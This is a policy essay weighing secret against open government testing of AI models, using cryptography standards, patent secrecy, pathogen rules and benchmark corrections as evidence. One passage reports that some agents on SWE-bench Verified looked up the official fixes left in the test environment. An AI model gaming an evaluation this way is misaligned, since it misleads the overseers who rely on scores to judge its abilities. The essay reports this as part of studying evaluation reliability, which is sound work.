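NIST's separate authority was valuable because it gave the open competitions an organiser whose main job was not breaking codes. But that authority was not enough to stop Dual_EC_DRBG when NIST lacked the expertise, or the confidence, to reject the NSA's design. A civilian AI testing body would have the same problem if it could legally publish a finding but had to rely on defence staff to judge whether it was right.

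Competition limited what the NSA could do in the AES contest. Its experts were one set of reviewers among many, and a hidden weakness would have had to get past rival designers who wanted to find one. The agency had more control over Dual_EC_DRBG because it supplied the design. AI testers could copy the AES contest by having several groups measure the same ability with their own questions. If a classified test gave a very different result from three open ones, officials would at least know that the difference needed explaining.

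Outsiders' ability to reproduce results is most useful when someone has to respond to what they find. Open research worked well when Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG about 14 months after NIST published it, but NIST had no duty to answer them, and companies kept using the generator until newspapers published the Snowden reports. Outsiders can reproduce very little nuclear weapons research, so cleared reviewers such as JASON are the best available substitute, though the public still has to trust them.

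Open competition and published reasons occurred together in all four standards, so these cases can't be used to tell which condition matters most. Open work in cryptography may also have survived mainly because banks and internet companies needed ciphers that foreign customers would trust, which gave the government a strong economic reason to tolerate it. There is no comparable market demand for testing whether AI models could help people make biological weapons.

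The December findings will be an early test of the duty to explain. According to Soghoian, NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. Cryptographers can debate whether the dates make sense if NIST also gives an approximate cost of attack for each algorithm. If it publishes only the dates, they will be in much the same position as the critics of DES in 1977.

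## What secrecy does to research and to outside checking

The history of cryptography shows how secrecy affected a few ciphers, but not how much research a whole field loses when its findings are kept secret. Economists have estimated that loss for patented inventions and university science, and other researchers have studied laboratories that work with dangerous germs. None of these studies was about AI. Most found that secrecy did harm, though the amount varied widely and one large group of inventors showed no loss in later citations.

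### Inventions locked away

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, on inventions from radar to synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all the remaining ones on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this release as a natural experiment, since an application from 1940 could have spent five years in secrecy, while one from the spring of 1945 spent only a few months.

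Gross counted how often later patents cited each invention, a rough measure of how much other inventors built on it. Officials had chosen the important inventions for secrecy, and these received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Because this would skew a direct comparison, Gross tested whether the gap between secret and open patents changed with the length of secrecy. It did for firms and inventors with no wartime research contract. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after allowing for technology and filing year.

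He found no such effect among government research contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so the people most likely to build on it may have known about it anyway. If that is the reason, the harm from secrecy depends heavily on who is allowed to know the secret.

Companies that received many secrecy orders in a technology were also less likely to patent in it again, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms without a government customer reacted most strongly. Gross can't tell whether the companies stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents.

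The secrecy did work, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only in 1945. The loss of follow-on work looks more like a delay than a permanent gap, because it shows up in patents filed three or four years later and then fades. The study's main weakness is that Gross couldn't observe follow-on patents granted during the war, because the Patent Office didn't print citations until 1947.

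De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, found a larger effect in peacetime. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Because nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, they studied the older patents that the secret inventions had built on. They matched 1,313 of these with 3,176 patents of the same technology, age and earlier citation record whose follow-on inventions had not been kept secret. While an order was in force, new inventions building on the older patent arrived about 40% more slowly. The shortfall continued after the order ended and also appeared among firms outside the defence industry.

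Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the two groups, and the most common technologies were radar, antennas and explosives. But the study is closer than Gross's to the choice an AI testing body faces, because it compares secrecy with disclosure rather than long secrecy with short.

Restricting the use of knowledge may do much less damage to research than hiding it. A gene patent, for example, lets everyone read about the gene but limits what they may do with it. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes claimed in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research and investment.

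### Scientists cut off from their rivals

The First World War interrupted science far more completely than any patent order. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, collected the papers and references in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations to recent enemy work fell by about 85% relative to work from home. Citations to the enemy's *pre-war* papers didn't fall disproportionately. This suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new work, because a patriotic refusal to cite the enemy would have affected the old papers too.

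Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who depended on the enemy's research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination, and the losses were largest among the most productive scientists.

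The war disrupted more than reading, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work, and when they allowed for changes affecting each field in each camp. Applying the result to AI testing is a bigger problem, because a government that withholds transcripts and some hacking scores still leaves most of the scientific literature open. The 30% figure is therefore better read as a warning about a complete break than as a forecast.

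### The price of security rules

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on who could hold dangerous germs. The rules restricted access to the germs and left publication alone, so they resemble limits on model weights more than a ban on reports. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change, with an unregulated bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as a control. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding:

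| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on the control also became more expensive, and dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Morse points out that the rules can't be blamed for all of this remaining rise, because the study didn't account for the kind of research being done or the rising price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also grew quickly after 2001, and a field that suddenly gets much more money may well produce fewer papers per dollar for a while.

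Several harms that scientists had predicted never happened. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass departure of American scientists and no small group of institutions controlling the field, and says the US Army became much more collaborative. The total number of papers rose, and collaboration with foreigners declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these germs, although many feared an accidental violation would damage their careers.

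### When waiting helps

*'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) found an advantage in keeping work private for a time. The experiment was a programming contest on a computational biology problem. The researchers divided 733 people into matched groups, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013). Some groups saw one another's solutions during the contest, and others saw them only at the end.

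Early sharing helped people efficiently improve solutions that already worked, but it narrowed the search. Boudreau and Lakhani found that people who had to wait to see others' solutions joined in greater numbers, worked harder and tried more varied approaches, although they spent much of that effort on poor ones. They conclude that delaying sharing may be better when nobody yet has a good solution.

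AI testers often have no agreed way to draw out a new ability, so several teams might do well to work separately and compare methods afterwards. This is an inference from programmers to testers, and it supports only a delay in sharing results, because everyone in the contest eventually saw them.

### What goes into a score

An AI model's test score depends on both the model and how it was tested. Testers choose the prompt, the tools and amount of computation the model may use, and how to grade its answers. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

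Readers need to know a test's computing budget to interpret its result, because a larger budget allows more attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries, testers who try once will probably report a failure. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty. One agency could truthfully report that the model broke in and another that it didn't, and a reader who knew neither budget would think the agencies disagreed.

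Grading can mislead even more. Let *t* be the true share of tasks the model solves, *s* the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The reported score is then

*r* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*).

If the model solves 5% of the tasks, and the grader passes 90% of successes (*s*) and 10% of failures (*f*), the reported score (*r*) is 14%, nearly three times the true rate (*t*). If testers also publish *s* and *f*, anyone can recover the true 5% using *t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). If they publish only the 14%, outsiders can't correct it and may not suspect that anything is wrong.

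An agency that tests every model the same way can rank them without publishing its method. The ranking becomes doubtful when the method suits one model better than another, for instance because the prompt resembles the ones that model was trained on. The agency also can't tell the public how its result of 14% compares with a university's 8% unless both describe their methods.

### Benchmarks that outsiders corrected

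The best direct evidence from AI itself that outside checking finds errors is that outsiders have corrected several prominent benchmarks since the start of 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, came out that January. In July the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse checked its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% had answers that contradicted published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key said oganesson, an artificial element that probably isn't a gas. The exam's reviewers didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. A review commissioned by the exam's creators put the figure for biology, chemistry and health at about 18%, and outsiders could examine that correction too.

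An error of that size can defeat the purpose of a safety test. If 29% of the answer key to a secret biology test were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 71%, and an agency that had set its alarm threshold at 75% would never raise the alarm.

Scoring mistakes can also reward a model for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examines τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. In some of the benchmark's airline tasks, the right response is to refuse the customer's request and change nothing, so an agent that gave empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks.

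In September 2025 researchers at Meta reported a different fault in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software. The test environment contained later versions of the programs, and some agents had looked up the official repair. The researchers could point to the commands in transcripts of the agents' work. From the scores alone, they could have seen only that the agents were doing well. The benchmark's maintainers changed the environment.

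All three benchmarks were public. It is reasonable to infer from these cases that secret AI tests contain more uncorrected errors, but nobody has a comparable count for secret tests, and agencies may find many of the errors themselves.

### Questions that models haven't seen

Measurements of AI also support the best argument for withholding test questions, which is that models can memorise the answers to published ones. They learn from huge collections of text, which may include the answers to a test on the internet, so a high score can reflect memory. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

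Private data can also make a test more realistic. A hospital may let testers use real patient scans only if nobody publishes them, and a power company may set the same condition for its network plans. A public imitation might leave out the complications that make the real task difficult.

In July 2026, NIST launched a platform on this principle, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can supply private data and a task, and developers can submit models for testing. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described the attraction as "exclusive data". According to NIST's road map (2026), withholding the data prevents developers from training on it and allows the use of material that its owners don't want to distribute. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, which restricts access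 to them without classifying them.

None of the first tasks listed in NIST's *AITE Overview* tests a dangerous capability. The tasks are reading measurements from quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons), checking whether software has identified genetic variants correctly, and spotting emergencies in video images. The methods are fairly open, although the data are closed. The page gives the number of trials and the scoring rule for each task and links to a test plan. NIST also published a draft method for designing AI evaluations and took comments on it until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

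The results are public in principle. According to the road map, a leaderboard will name each model and give its scores and their uncertainty. NIST also identifies the organisations that submit models, according to the overview. In mid-August, however, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, called "Example Model 1". This was still an early stage, weeks after the launch, so the lack of scores does not mean that NIST has broken its commitment.

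Outsiders can spot an anomaly in the published scores in this table, but they need the images and answers to explain it. On the genetic task, the example model had an average error rate of 56%, with a confidence interval of 55% to 57%, while random guessing would give about 50%. With 10,000 trials, bad luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. The model may have consistently misread the images, the prompt may have been confusing, or the answer key may be faulty.

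NIST could narrow that gap by publishing each set of questions when it retires the set, so that outsiders could check old results without helping anyone prepare for new tests. This would work for questions on quantum dots, but not for questions on making a virus, which may be as dangerous in five years as they are now. For those, the government needs reviewers who can see the secret material.

### Checking behind closed doors

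Reviewers who work in secret have to look for two opposite mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists memo on Executive Order 14409 points out that the NSA might wrongly label a harmless model a "covered frontier model" and delay its release, or might miss a dangerous one. A company has every reason to complain about the first mistake but no commercial reason to report the second, and the public won't know that a test took place. Internal reviewers would therefore do well to spend much of their time on models that passed.

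Cleared panels are good at finding faults in method, as the JASON scientists' work on plutonium suggests, but they are small. Suppose each of 12 panel members has a 5% chance of noticing an obscure error. The panel then has a 46% chance of catching it. If 500 outsiders read the same report less carefully and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one catches it is over 99%. These numbers are invented, and few technical reports get 500 attentive readers, but the example shows why careful experts can miss something that a crowd finds. A panel also normally answers the questions its sponsor asks, while outsiders can choose their own, as FutureHouse did when it checked Humanity's Last Exam without being asked.

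**Rival agencies** can catch technical errors if they have their own expertise. In 2002 the CIA judged that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to that and more likely meant for rockets. Inspectors largely confirmed this after the invasion. But the CIA's view prevailed in the official estimate, and the public version mentioned disagreement without revealing that the doubters included the government's leading centrifuge experts. Spotting the problem wasn't enough, as with the warning about Dual_EC_DRBG. Rival AI testers would also need to work separately and exchange methods only after each had reported a score.

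**Inspectors general**, the watchdogs inside US departments, can demand files and compare what officials did with what the rules required. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The inspector general then reviewed 29 other applications. The FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all had apparent errors. FBI supervisors, government lawyers and judges had already approved the applications. An inspector general could find that an AI tester had changed a threshold or ignored a failed run, but would need outside specialists to judge whether the original threshold made sense.

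**Congressional committees** have the most power, since they can summon officials and cut budgets, but few of their staff could rerun an AI test. They are best placed to catch officials who exaggerate or bury a finding. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgements in the Iraq estimate either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. That conclusion came 16 months after the war began, and a frontier AI model may be obsolete in less time.

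The memo also cites FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services. Independent assessors write the security report, and a federal official decides whether to approve the service. This arrangement makes it harder for officials to adjust a technical result to suit a decision they have already made. It can't show that the standard itself is right, because the assessors apply the standard they are given.

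### Who will do the work

Academic researchers get jobs, grants and promotions largely through publications. A young scientist who spends three years on classified AI tests may have nothing to show a university afterwards. This could plausibly discourage good people from joining a secret testing programme, but for AI that is conjecture. The NSA has recruited mathematicians for decades despite its secrecy, and some testers may care more about early access to powerful models than about publishing.

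The evidence from pathogen research is slight. Dias and colleagues found that new scientists entered the field after 2002 but many didn't stay. They didn't see this pattern among researchers studying the unregulated bacterium. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed subjects after finishing their degrees. The pattern may be due as much to new money attracting scientists as to the rules driving them away.

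The evidence about researchers with foreign ties is better, though it concerns suspicion rather than secrecy. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, covers more than 113,000 scientists between 2015 and 2021, when the US government was investigating foreign influence on research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with partners in other countries, especially when the measure of productivity included citations. The decline was greatest in fields with a lot of federal health funding and many Chinese collaborations.

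AI safety also depends on international collaboration, so a classified programme that treated foreign contacts as a risk might have a similar effect. Researchers might drop useful partnerships to protect their chances of getting a clearance. Uncleared researchers could continue their own work, but like the inventors without contracts in Gross's study, they wouldn't know what people inside the programme had already found. They might spend a year developing a test that a government laboratory had tried and abandoned.

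A testing body could measure some of these effects in AI directly. It could take reports it had already judged safe to publish and randomly assign half to be released at once and half six months later. It could then count the corrections and follow-up studies each group attracted over the same period. But at the recent rate of three reports on named models in six months, CAISI would need almost seven years to collect 40.
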